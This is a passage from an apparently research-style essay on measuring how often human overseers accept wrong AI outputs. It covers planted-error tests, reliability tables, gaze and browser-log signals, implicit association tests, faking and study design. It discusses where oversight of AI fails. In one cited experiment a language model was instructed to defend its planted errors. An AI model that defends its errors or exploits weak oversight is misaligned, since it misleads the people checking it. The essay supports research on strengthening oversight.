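An employer could measure these rates in working overseers by planting outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then reveals that the threat was fictional after the screener decides. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could not otherwise learn how often a particular screener would miss one.

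AI errors are more common than bombs but still too rare for a quick test. If a system is wrong on 2% of cases, an overseer has to review about 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors. Someone else would have to establish the right answer to all 1,000, since nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong. Overseers would also get different errors, and one might have a set that is easier to catch. Planting errors solves both problems because the employer already knows the answers and can give every overseer the same errors.

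Twenty errors may still be too few to rank people. Suppose the only noise is chance, all errors are equally hard to spot, and overseers on average accept half of them. The expected correlation between each person's results on two such sets of errors is:

reliability = *V* / (*V* + [*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*] / *n*)

Here *m* is the average share of errors that overseers accept (0.5), *V* is the variance in overseers' true shares, and *n* is the number of errors each overseer sees. The table uses standard deviations of 10 and 20 percentage points for the true shares.

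| Errors per person | Ordinary cases needed at a 2% error rate | Reliability if people differ by 10 points | Reliability if people differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The first row matches the number of flawed cases in the Pakistani physician trial. Even the other rows are optimistic, because they leave out day-to-day changes in people.

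Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are. A crude error, such as a report about the wrong patient, would make everyone look vigilant. Knocton and colleagues measured the visual noise in each sonar image and applied the same noise to a picture of a mine before inserting it, so that shadows and reflections looked right. For AI outputs, the simplest solution is probably to reuse errors the system has made.

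Long written outputs need a different unit of measurement because a report can be partly right. Peh and colleagues suggest counting statements when testing how well people check AI-assisted work. The hit rate is the share of unsupported statements that the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that the person changes. These rates wouldn't capture all overreliance. As Ibrahim and colleagues observe, people often use a language model over many exchanges, and its influence on how they frame a problem may leave no single wrong statement to catch.

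Planting too many errors can also distort the test. Adding 20 to a batch of 200 cases would raise the error rate from 2% to 12%, and overseers might notice that the system had become worse and start checking everything. Spreading the same 20 over 1,000 cases would keep the rate at about 4%, but the test would take as long as waiting for natural errors. Researchers running laboratory experiments usually opt for the shorter test. Half of Knocton and colleagues' sonar images contained a mine, for example, and wrong suggestions were common in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. People who see errors this often have good reason to stay alert, so such experiments may underestimate how many rare errors people would miss.

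Employers also have to prevent planted errors from doing harm. A false finding must not reach the patient's record, and a dangerous command must not run, even if the overseer accepts it. The software has to withdraw the error as soon as the overseer decides, which is easy for a marked scan but harder if colleagues can already see the result.

### What happens when people know

If overseers know that errors have been planted, some might check more carefully, which would raise their sensitivity. Others might lower their criterion and reject more outputs of all kinds, which would waste time on correct ones. An employer that counted only the planted errors people caught would mistake this extra rejection for more careful checking, so it also has to record how many correct outputs they reject.

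Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Even so, if a hospital announced a week of planted errors, its radiologists would probably be more careful than usual that week. The results would show how well they can catch errors when they are looking for them, but would be weaker evidence of how often they normally look.

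Making planted fakes a permanent part of the job reduces this problem. Airport screeners know that the system inserts fake threat images, but not when, so the vigilance this produces is their normal behaviour, and the test may improve oversight as well as measure it. The images have to change, though. Peh and colleagues warn that a test question no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among candidates. Overseers who work together will soon describe the memorable fakes to each other.

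### Is overreliance a lasting trait?

A score from January can predict mistakes in June only if the people who overrely in January still do so in June. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions and few examine how it develops over time.

People differ in how much they rely on AI within a single session. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), members of the public judged whether skin marks were cancerous. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, some were much more likely than others to switch. Age and familiarity with statistics were related to switching. But each person judged only 15 images, so much of the variation could be chance. The AI was wrong on only three of them, so the study provides very little evidence about who tends to accept wrong advice.

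Evidence from other kinds of tests suggests that results may not carry over well between tasks. Peh and colleagues describe a long-standing finding from practical tests in education that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. A radiologist who catches errors in chest scans could miss them in mammograms. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study handed over some tasks to automation more than twice as often as others. One task can therefore give a misleading picture of how much someone uses automation, though this difference doesn't show that the aviators' ranking changed from task to task.

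There is some evidence that the ability to perform well with AI is lasting. Peh and colleagues cite work by Riedl and Weidmann, who separated how well people perform alone from how well they perform with AI and found that the second is a distinct trait. But "trait" here means that the ability shows up across the questions in a test, which does not prove that it lasts for months. The trait also covers overall performance with AI, which can be high even when someone misses many errors, as A performed slightly better than B while missing four times as many.

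Skill at the task itself may be a better guide. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without AI, those who did well alone also did well with its advice. High and low performers did not differ systematically in how they used the advice. An employer could therefore learn a good deal about an overseer's likely accuracy by testing them without the AI, but would not learn whether they give up right answers when the AI disagrees.

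A task can produce a strong effect in almost everyone and still rank people badly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner described this as the "reliability paradox" in 2018. They gave volunteers seven classic tests of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and nearly everyone is slower than when the word and ink match. Such effects are among the most dependable in psychology, yet their retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were low.

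This is because reliability depends on how much people differ from each other. An effect is easiest to demonstrate when everyone shows it to a similar degree, because little variation obscures the average. But when people are that similar, even a little noise can change their ranking. In the table of planted errors, reliability with 20 errors per person is 0.79 when overseers differ widely and 0.45 when they differ less, although the average overseer accepts half the errors in both cases.

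Many of the strongest experiments on overreliance may have this weakness. Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but an effect that occurs in nearly everyone may be a poor basis for deciding who is most at risk. Measures that subtract one condition from another are especially vulnerable, because subtraction removes much of what is stable about a person and combines the noise from both conditions. This may be why the extra acceptance of answers labelled ChatGPT was such a noisy measure in Fabio and colleagues' experiment.

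A better study would give the same overseers two different tasks, each with at least 50 planted errors, and repeat both a few months later. It should report sensitivity (skill at spotting errors) and criterion (readiness to reject a machine's output) separately, because they may not be equally stable. Criterion might carry over from chest scans to mammograms, while sensitivity probably depends on knowing each kind of image. If so, criterion would be a lasting trait that an attitude test might predict.

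## Can eye movements and response times stand in for an attitude test?

Some researchers also use "implicit" for signals they record while people work with an AI, such as where people look, how long they take and whether they open a source. In this use, the word can only mean "indirect". *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts explicit self-reports with implicit eye-tracking signals.

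Unlike an IAT, an eye tracker or a browser log records attention and effort on the task itself. These measures are closer to oversight, since an overseer who never looks at the evidence can catch an error only through luck or prior knowledge. But an IAT gives each person the same words under two pairings, which limits the reasons for a difference in speed. At work, every case is different, and people may look longer at one scan than another for many reasons. So far, eye-tracking and log data show that people differ a lot in how much they check, but they are only weak evidence of who will accept a wrong answer.

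### Watching the automation

People who trust a system presumably watch it less. In Patton's review, the average correlation between stated trust and monitoring was −0.14. One study measured monitoring by whether people clicked for more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, which takes more effort than a glance. Without that study, the average was −0.31, so trust would account for about 10% of the variation in monitoring. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust because it is more strongly linked to trust than reliance is (0.15).

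The evidence for this is very thin. The −0.31 is a simple average of three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from a sample of six. Weighting by sample size changes it to −0.27, and changes the average that includes the clicking study from −0.14 to −0.04. Only the clicking study's correlation is statistically significant by an ordinary test, and it is positive (0.35), meaning that people who trusted the automation more also looked up more information.

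Researchers from NASA and Old Dominion University found a clearer pattern when they combined three experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people looked less at the automated task if they thought the automation performed well. Trust in how the automation works, or in its intended purpose, had no such link with looking. A few questions about performance might therefore predict monitoring better than a questionnaire that combines all three kinds of trust.

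In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people completed three sessions in which they tracked a target and monitored a system with the help of a signalling aid. As they gained experience, they trusted the aid's performance more and looked at the monitoring task less. The paper suggests that experience can help people match their trust to what a system can do. But the aid was only 70% reliable throughout, so looking less could also reflect growing complacency. The averages also don't show whether the people who trusted the aid most looked least.

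People may also look at an automated task less because they are busy, rather than because they trust it more. Patton describes two experiments in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose. Their trust stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other.

### Looking at the answer or the evidence

Looking more at an AI's suggestions can also be associated with relying on them more. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people a structure made of coloured cubes and asked them to fill in a grid to show how it looked from above or below. An AI's suggested grid appeared once they had filled in four squares. The share of time people spent looking at the suggestion had a strong positive correlation with how much their answers agreed with it.

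This result is compatible with the monitoring studies because people were looking at different things. Watching an automated task is a way of checking it, but anyone who wanted to copy the AI's grid square by square had to keep looking at it. The AI's accuracy also ranged from about 49% in one group to 100% in another, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the AIs rather than between the people. In radiology, an eye tracker would at least have to separate time spent looking at the AI's marks from time spent looking at the rest of the scan. Even then, a long look at a mark could mean that the radiologist was either inspecting it carefully or copying it.

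Gaze does have one important advantage over counting accepted errors. Errors are rare in most systems, but an eye tracker collects data on every case, including those where the AI is right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RelEYEance* that judging reliance by outcomes alone can overlook whether people properly verified the AI's output. For example, an overseer who accepts a correct alert without looking gets the same result as one who checked it.

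It is less clear whether software can interpret those data. Sun and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 54 people as they judged whether 12 claims were true. Each person received correct AI advice on four claims, incorrect advice on four and no advice on four. The researchers trained models to predict people's mental effort, confidence and accuracy from their eye movements. The most useful signals differed between the three conditions, and models trained on data from all three did not work consistently in each. This makes gaze data harder to use in oversight, because the meaning of a gaze pattern may depend on whether the AI is right, which the overseer is supposed to find out.

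Adding background information about people, including their questionnaire answers about trusting technology, improved the models' predictions for new participants. Questionnaires and gaze may therefore work better together. However, the models did not predict reliance, so the study doesn't show that gaze could identify people who rely too much on AI.

### Opening the sources

Checking the AI's answer against another source is easier to interpret than a glance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. About half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199, 82 opened a site other than an AI tool on every question, and 63 never opened one.

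Checking was therefore mostly a personal habit. If the study's estimates are right, about 90% of the variation its model left unexplained was between people. An employer would need consistent differences like this to rank overseers, but participants answered all six questions in one session and nobody retested them later. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

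Participants who said they trusted chatbots checked much less and accepted more wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly doubled with each standard deviation of trust. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so people who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings.

The number of pages people opened did not predict whether they accepted wrong answers, but this doesn't show that checking is useless. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could have seemed to confirm them. The analysis also controlled for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, a rating they gave after answering. Someone who had looked up the answer and found a mistake would probably rate the question as difficult for the chatbot, so controlling for that rating could hide much of the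 benefit of checking.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did find a benefit in another experiment. Its 308 participants answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a language model, which provided links to sources for four of the questions. The links mostly led to accurate information, but 189 participants never opened one, and only 45 opened one on all four questions.

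| | Right answer after opening a source | Right answer without opening one |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Model was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% |

People who opened a source accepted fewer wrong answers, perhaps because they were more careful in general. But they still accepted the model's wrong answer 63% of the time, so an employer who assumed that an overseer who opened a source had caught the error would usually be wrong. As in the chatbot experiment, people opened sources about equally often whether the model was right or wrong.

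### Time and hesitation

Response time is the easiest signal to collect, but it does not always change in the same direction when the AI is wrong. When the language model gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people spent less time on wrong answers (53 seconds on average) than on right ones (63 seconds). When the same answers came with sources but no explanation, people spent more time on wrong answers (83 seconds) than on right ones (74 seconds).

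People usually get the questions wrong by themselves, so the model's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. When sources were available, some people noticed a conflict and took time to resolve it. People may therefore slow down only when something seems wrong. If so, a fast response to a convincing error would look the same as a fast response to a correct answer.

Hesitation can also accompany overreliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of 77 people who used a language model with planted errors. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. In the ranking task, a long pause followed by typing and deleting a message to the model appeared among nine highly overreliant people but in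 none of the groups with low overreliance. Several highly overreliant people said they had questioned the model's answer, and one reported that it "convinced me". These people had good reason to hesitate, but they checked the answer with the model itself, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors.

Heavy copying was another sign of overreliance. When planning the trip, highly overreliant people copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while others did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. But the overreliance score counted the planted errors left in the final plan, and many of those errors got there through pasting, so copying is partly the overreliance itself rather than an advance warning of it. Reading the task carefully before turning to the model was associated with low overreliance and is a more promising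 predictor because it happens earlier.

These patterns still need to be tested on new people. Liu and colleagues began with 154 groups of similar behaviour and based their main findings on 18, so some patterns may not appear again. They say they have too little data for a predictive model, and that difficulty, time pressure and lack of expertise can produce the same behaviour as overreliance.

### Signals from the body

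Some researchers try to measure trust through heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) or electrical activity in the brain. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, notes that these signals may avoid some problems of self-report but have their own weaknesses.

The main objection to using heart rate and skin conductance is that they respond to arousal, whatever causes it. An overseer's heart may beat faster because they distrust the AI, because a patient is seriously ill or because they have just climbed the stairs. A calm overseer may trust the system, feel sure of their own judgement or be bored. Pupil size has a similar problem, since pupils widen both with mental effort and in dim light.

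Studies of whether physiological signals can measure trust have had mixed results. Cao and Huang describe an experiment with virtual agents in which an agent's accuracy was closely related to how much people trusted it but had no significant effect on their heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity. A study of automated driving found no correlation between stated trust and variation in heart rate. In another experiment, however, skin conductance and brain activity did help predict whether people would trust an AI's suggestion. Even a signal that measured trust perfectly would predict reliance poorly, because trust and reliance are only weakly linked.

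### What a short look means

A radiologist who accepts an AI's finding after a few seconds may have stopped checking. They may also be skilled enough to see at once that it is right, or have good reason to think the case is easy and the AI rarely gets such cases wrong. Response time alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The invented figures below show what else a researcher needs to record. Three radiologists each review 90 easy scans and 10 hard ones. The AI is wrong on five of the easy scans and five of the hard ones.

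| Radiologist | Time per easy scan | Time per hard scan | Average time | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 seconds | 35 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| D | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| E | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 of 10 |

C, D and E all have the same average time. Recording how hard each scan was shows that C works faster on easy scans and slower on hard ones, while D does not. But D and E have identical times on both kinds of scan, so they can be told apart only by also recording whether the AI was right. That record shows that E works quickly and well, while D misses most of the AI's errors.

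Researchers should measure difficulty independently, such as by how often other radiologists get the same scan right without AI. The overseer's own impression is a poor substitute. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, including the correct ones. Researchers also need to know how often the AI is wrong on similar cases to judge whether a quick acceptance was justified.

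With these records, researchers could measure how much longer each person spends on wrong outputs than on right ones of similar difficulty. Someone who slows down for errors is probably noticing something, even if they don't always reject the output. But like other measures based on subtraction, this one would require showing each person many wrong outputs. Researchers who planted that many could also simply count how many each person accepted.

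## Could any such score be used to select, train or monitor overseers?

A large employer could use a score that weakly predicts overreliance to decide which overseers' work to check first, but could not fairly use it to choose overseers. Both points follow largely from how weak the prediction is, so they apply to trust questionnaires and eye movements as well as to the IAT.

### Flagging the highest-scoring fifth

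Suppose an employer has 500 overseers and wants to find the 100 who overrely most. It tests everyone and flags the 100 with the highest scores. The table shows the expected results at different correlations, assuming scores and overreliance both follow a bell curve. The employer flags as many people as it is looking for, so the number missed equals the number wrongly flagged.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged (and missed) | Flagged but less overreliant than most colleagues |
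|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing at random | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.10 | IAT average in the 2019 meta-analysis | 24 | 76 | 44 |
| 0.15 | Average for stated trust in Patton's review | 26 | 74 | 42 |
| 0.27 | IAT average in the 2009 meta-analysis | 32 | 68 | 35 |
| 0.37 | IAT average in the 13 best-designed studies | 37 | 63 | 29 |

At a correlation of 0.10, the 100 people the test flags include four more of the people it is meant to find than a random 100 would. Forty-four of those flagged are in the more careful half of the staff. Even at 0.37, which is optimistic for a new test, nearly two-thirds of the people it flags are flagged wrongly.

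The harm to people who are wrongly flagged depends on what the employer does next. An hour of practice on planted errors takes up their time but may teach them something. They could instead lose the work, or a promotion that depends on it, because of how fast they sorted words. They would also have little chance to defend themselves, because nobody has accused them of a particular mistake.

The overseers the test misses may be the larger danger. At 0.10, it misses 76 of the 100 most overreliant overseers. They keep working as before, and their manager may check them less because they passed.

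A weak predictor can still be useful when there are many people and a wrong flag does little harm. An insurer with 50,000 claims checkers might have time to audit 10,000 of them. A random audit would include about 2,000 of the 10,000 most overreliant checkers. Auditing the 10,000 with the highest scores would include about 2,400, if the score correlated with overreliance at 0.10. Finding those extra 400 could be worthwhile if the score cost almost nothing.

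If an IAT takes ten minutes, testing 500 overseers takes about 83 hours and finds four extra people. If the follow-up is a one-hour test with planted errors, the employer could find four more people in 20 hours by giving it to another 20 overseers chosen at random. The IAT would be as efficient as these extra follow-up tests only at a correlation of about 0.37. Two questions about trust, at 20 seconds per person, would take less than three hours and find six extra people at a correlation of 0.15. If the employer can give everyone the follow-up test, it doesn't need to screen them first.

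A weak score is almost useless in a small team. If a department used a score with a correlation of 0.10 to flag two of its ten radiologists, it would correctly flag about 0.5 people on average, compared with 0.4 by chance.

### Advice against diagnosing individuals

Project Implicit, which runs the public IATs, says in its *Ethical Considerations* that the IAT "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes", such as hiring or deciding whether someone is qualified. Its reason is that the test is not reliable enough to diagnose individuals. It considers using the test to choose jurors unjustifiable, but approves of using it to teach jurors about implicit bias.

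Project Implicit also considers it unethical to pressure people into taking the tests on its site, and says that employers should not demand a screenshot of anyone's result. It accepts the criticism that the IAT does not predict behaviour well, but says the test is meant to encourage reflection. That is a reasonable defence of the IAT as a teaching tool, but not as a way to choose overseers, because an employer would need it to predict how they will behave.

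Greenwald and colleagues also reject diagnosing a person from one test, but they would accept the average of eight. However, a reliable measure of someone's attitude may still be a poor guide to their behaviour. If one IAT correlates at 0.10 with overreliance, the average of eight should correlate at about 0.13. The employer in the example would give 4,000 tests instead of 500, and would correctly flag about 25 people instead of 24.

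Cummins and Hussey make the same distinction, calling precision necessary but not sufficient because a very precise score is little evidence of what the test measures. The IAT is also not precise enough. Distinguishing a weak bias from a moderate one under Project Implicit's old labels would require a person's 95% confidence interval to be at most 0.4 wide, but the narrowest interval at any of the cut-offs was 0.58.

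Monitoring one person over time is harder still, because the difference between two scores contains the noise from both. With a retest reliability of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43, one overseer's D score would have to change by about 0.84 before the employer could be reasonably sure the change was not noise. That is more than the gap between "no bias" (0) and "strong bias" (0.65) under the old labels. The average for a team of 20 would have to change by only about 0.19, so an employer could notice a shift in the team's attitude but would not know whether the team was missing more errors.

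### Faking

An overseer whose job depends on an IAT has a reason to fake the result. In the earlier worked example, a gap of a tenth of a second between the two pairings produced a D score of −0.46. Someone with no preference could look sceptical of AI by pausing for that tenth of a second whenever AI shared a key with pleasant words.

*The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, a 2015 paper on attitudes to doping in sport, describes faking an IAT the first time someone takes it as almost impossible. It adds that people can fake the test to some extent once they know the format, and that giving them a strategy helps even more. A job applicant could learn the format from the free tests online.

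*On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* points out that repeating the test to make it more reliable also makes people better at faking it, so eight sessions would give a dishonest overseer plenty of practice.

Faked results are hard to detect. Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022), in *Lying on the Dissection Table*, cite a study in which experts who examined IAT records identified fakers no better than chance. They tried machine learning on seven datasets with 1,039 people, who had completed IATs or questionnaires either honestly or while faking. Some of the fakers had been told how, and some had practised. The software's success ranged from chance to 100%, depending on the conditions, and it detected faked low scores better than faked high ones. The tests measured extraversion, conscientiousness, self-esteem and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), so it is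 unclear how well the method would work for attitudes to AI.

Even a fairly good detector of faking would flag many honest people. Suppose 50 of the 500 overseers fake the test, and the detector flags 80% of them but also 20% of the others. It would flag 40 fakers and 90 honest people.

Röhner and colleagues cite evidence that people fake questionnaires more than IATs, which is an advantage of the IAT. A test with planted errors is harder to fake than either, because overseers have to find the errors to do well. They could look careful by rejecting everything, but this would show up in the number of correct outputs they rejected.

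### Changing the score to change the behaviour

An employer could also use an implicit test in training. After their experiment with the X-ray screening aid, Merritt and colleagues suggested that implicit attitude to automation might be a "lever" for calibrating trust, or matching it to how good the system is. If liking AI makes people overrely on it, a course that reduced their implicit liking might make them more careful.

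Training overseers by changing their implicit attitudes works only if their behaviour changes as a result. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, tested this assumption using 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. They sorted the procedures into 12 categories, including a neutral one for control conditions, and used network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. For example, if some experiments compare A with B and others compare A with C, the method can also estimate how B compares with C.

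Several kinds of procedure changed implicit scores slightly. Showing people examples that contradicted an association, such as pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people, weakened it by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Giving people a goal, such as appearing unprejudiced, had the largest effect, at 0.29. In some of these experiments, researchers told participants to show no bias on the test, so part of the effect may come from people deliberately changing how they took it. A training course could similarly teach overseers to score better without making them more careful.

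The effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. Directly weakening associations changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations. The clear exception was a group of six procedures that threatened people's sense of who they were, for example by suggesting that they might confirm a negative stereotype. These changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but hardly affected implicit scores (0.05), so they probably affected behaviour in some other way.

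Forscher and colleagues also estimated how much of each procedure's effect on behaviour came from the change in implicit scores. In the 63 samples with suitable data, they found no evidence that any of it did.

That result is weaker evidence against a causal link than it may seem. In these experiments, implicit scores and behaviour correlated at 0.09. If that correlation were entirely causal, a procedure that changed scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting such a small effect reliably would require roughly 37,000 people in each group, so the 63 samples could easily have missed it.

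But an effect that small would be of little use to an employer. If the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the training would lower that share by about 0.4 points. Correcting for noise in the implicit test might double the reduction to about 0.8 points.

The meta-analysis has other limits. About 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, only 3% involved procedures longer than one session, and about 7% measured implicit scores again after a delay. Nearly two-thirds of the research concerned relations between social groups. A long course for professionals could have a larger effect, although the nine methods of reducing racial bias that researchers tried on college campuses had little or no effect after a few days.

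Forscher and colleagues also left out experiments that created new attitudes, which may be closer to a hospital introducing an unfamiliar AI system. In one that they describe, Smith, Ratliff and Nosek randomly attributed new policy proposals to Democrats or Republicans, in samples of 732 and 621 people. The change in implicit attitudes accounted for the change in what people said about the policies, both immediately and five days later. If Merritt and colleagues' lever works anywhere, it may be in an overseer's first days with a system. But the outcome in that experiment was also an attitude, so it does not show that behaviour would change.

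Even if shifting overseers' implicit attitudes changed how much they relied on AI, it might not calibrate their trust, because overseers who came to like AI less would probably reject more of its correct outputs as well as more of its errors.

An employer could easily misjudge the effect of such a course. Project Implicit warns that scores may change simply because people have taken the test before, and it discourages before-and-after testing without a control group. A fair trial would randomly assign overseers to the course or to ordinary work, then measure both their IAT scores and how many planted errors they missed.

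### A study that could settle the question

*Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a 2022 editorial, calls the IAT's added value beyond self-report "negligible". Kurdi and colleagues' meta-analysis was more favourable. Neither is about AI, so a direct test on working overseers would be worthwhile.

The study should recruit people who already supervise an AI system at work. Each would take an IAT matched to that system, such as one for radiologists that shows the same scans with and without the AI's marks. They would also take an unrelated IAT, in case skill at sorting predicts overreliance by itself. Weeks later, the researchers would start planting errors in participants' ordinary work and record how many wrong outputs they accepted and how many right ones they rejected. Managers should never see anyone's scores.

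The IAT would have to predict reliance better than measures that are easier to collect, such as years of experience, trust in the particular system and confidence in doing the task alone. Need for cognition is another candidate, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people who score low on it are more likely to overrely on AI.

The strongest alternative to an implicit measure is probably past reliance. Suppose overseers review 50 planted errors in a first round, and the true share they accept has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across overseers. If those true shares stayed the same, the first round would correctly flag about 55 of the 100 most overreliant people in the second. If they correlated at only 0.5 between rounds, it would still correctly flag about 35, nearly as many as an IAT with a correlation of 0.37.

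For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study would need about 783 participants if the true correlation is 0.10, 347 if it is 0.15 and 55 if it is 0.37. A study with 55 radiologists would be much easier to run, but it would probably miss a correlation of the size that earlier research suggests is most likely.

Showing that the IAT improves on the questionnaires' predictions takes even more people. If its correlation drops from 0.10 to 0.07 after accounting for the questionnaires, the researchers would need about 1,600 participants. Few hospitals employ that many radiologists, so several hospital groups would have to cooperate, or the study could use a more common kind of overseer, such as programmers who approve the actions of AI agents.

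The researchers should publish their analysis plan before they collect any data. The plan should specify how they will score the IAT, whom they will exclude, which rival measures they will include and how large an improvement would justify using the test. For example, they could require the IAT to identify at least five more of the 100 most overreliant people than the rival measures do. Without a published plan, they could try several scoring methods and report the one that happened to work best.

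A second site would show whether the result depends on one workplace or one AI system. If the true correlation is 0.10 and each site has 783 people, the chance of a significant result at both sites is only 64%. The plan should therefore combine the data from both sites into one estimate instead of requiring a significant result at each.

Even a clearly successful study might not justify an employer using the score to select overseers. If 783 people produced a correlation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.17, and the number correctly flagged out of 100 could be anywhere from about 21 to 27. Volunteers also have no reason to fake their results when their scores won't affect their jobs, so the ranking might change in real selection. To test this, the researchers could ask some participants to retake the test while trying to look as careful as possible.

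### Changing the work instead

Removing overreliant people would reduce overreliance only modestly, even if a test could identify them perfectly. Suppose overseers accept half of all wrong outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the employer removed the most overreliant fifth, the average for the rest would fall to about 43%. If the employer instead removed the fifth who scored highest on a test that correlates with overreliance at 0.10, the average would fall only to 49.3%. With a correlation of 0.37, it would fall to 47.4%.

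The remaining 80% of the staff would also have to review 25% more outputs each. If heavier workloads make people less careful, the resulting errors could easily cancel out a gain of less than one percentage point.

Changing the work affects everyone, so the employer doesn't have to identify the people at risk. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused the dangerous command less often after many prompts. If the number of prompts caused the drop, cutting routine requests could raise refusals by up to about 12 percentage points among people late in a session, but by only about 3 points overall. Most testers approved the command even early in a session.

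Handing the decision to software made a much larger difference in the same research, since Anthropic's automatic check blocked most of the dangerous commands. The check protects people from errors it can detect, but it doesn't make the overseer better at catching the rest.

Changing how a system presents its output can also help. Ibrahim and colleagues list several features that affect reliance, including signs of how certain the AI is and extra steps that slow the user down. They also note that an effortless interface, or an organisation that treats the AI as an authority, may lead people to think checking is unnecessary. However, the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people reject wrong advice.

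An employer should therefore test a new design before relying on it, which takes far fewer people than validating an IAT. Each overseer can work with both the old and new designs, so lasting differences between people cancel out. Suppose each overseer gets 50 planted errors with each design, and the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across overseers. About 65 overseers would then be enough to detect an average drop of five percentage points in the share of errors they accept, compared with 783 to detect an IAT correlation of 0.10.
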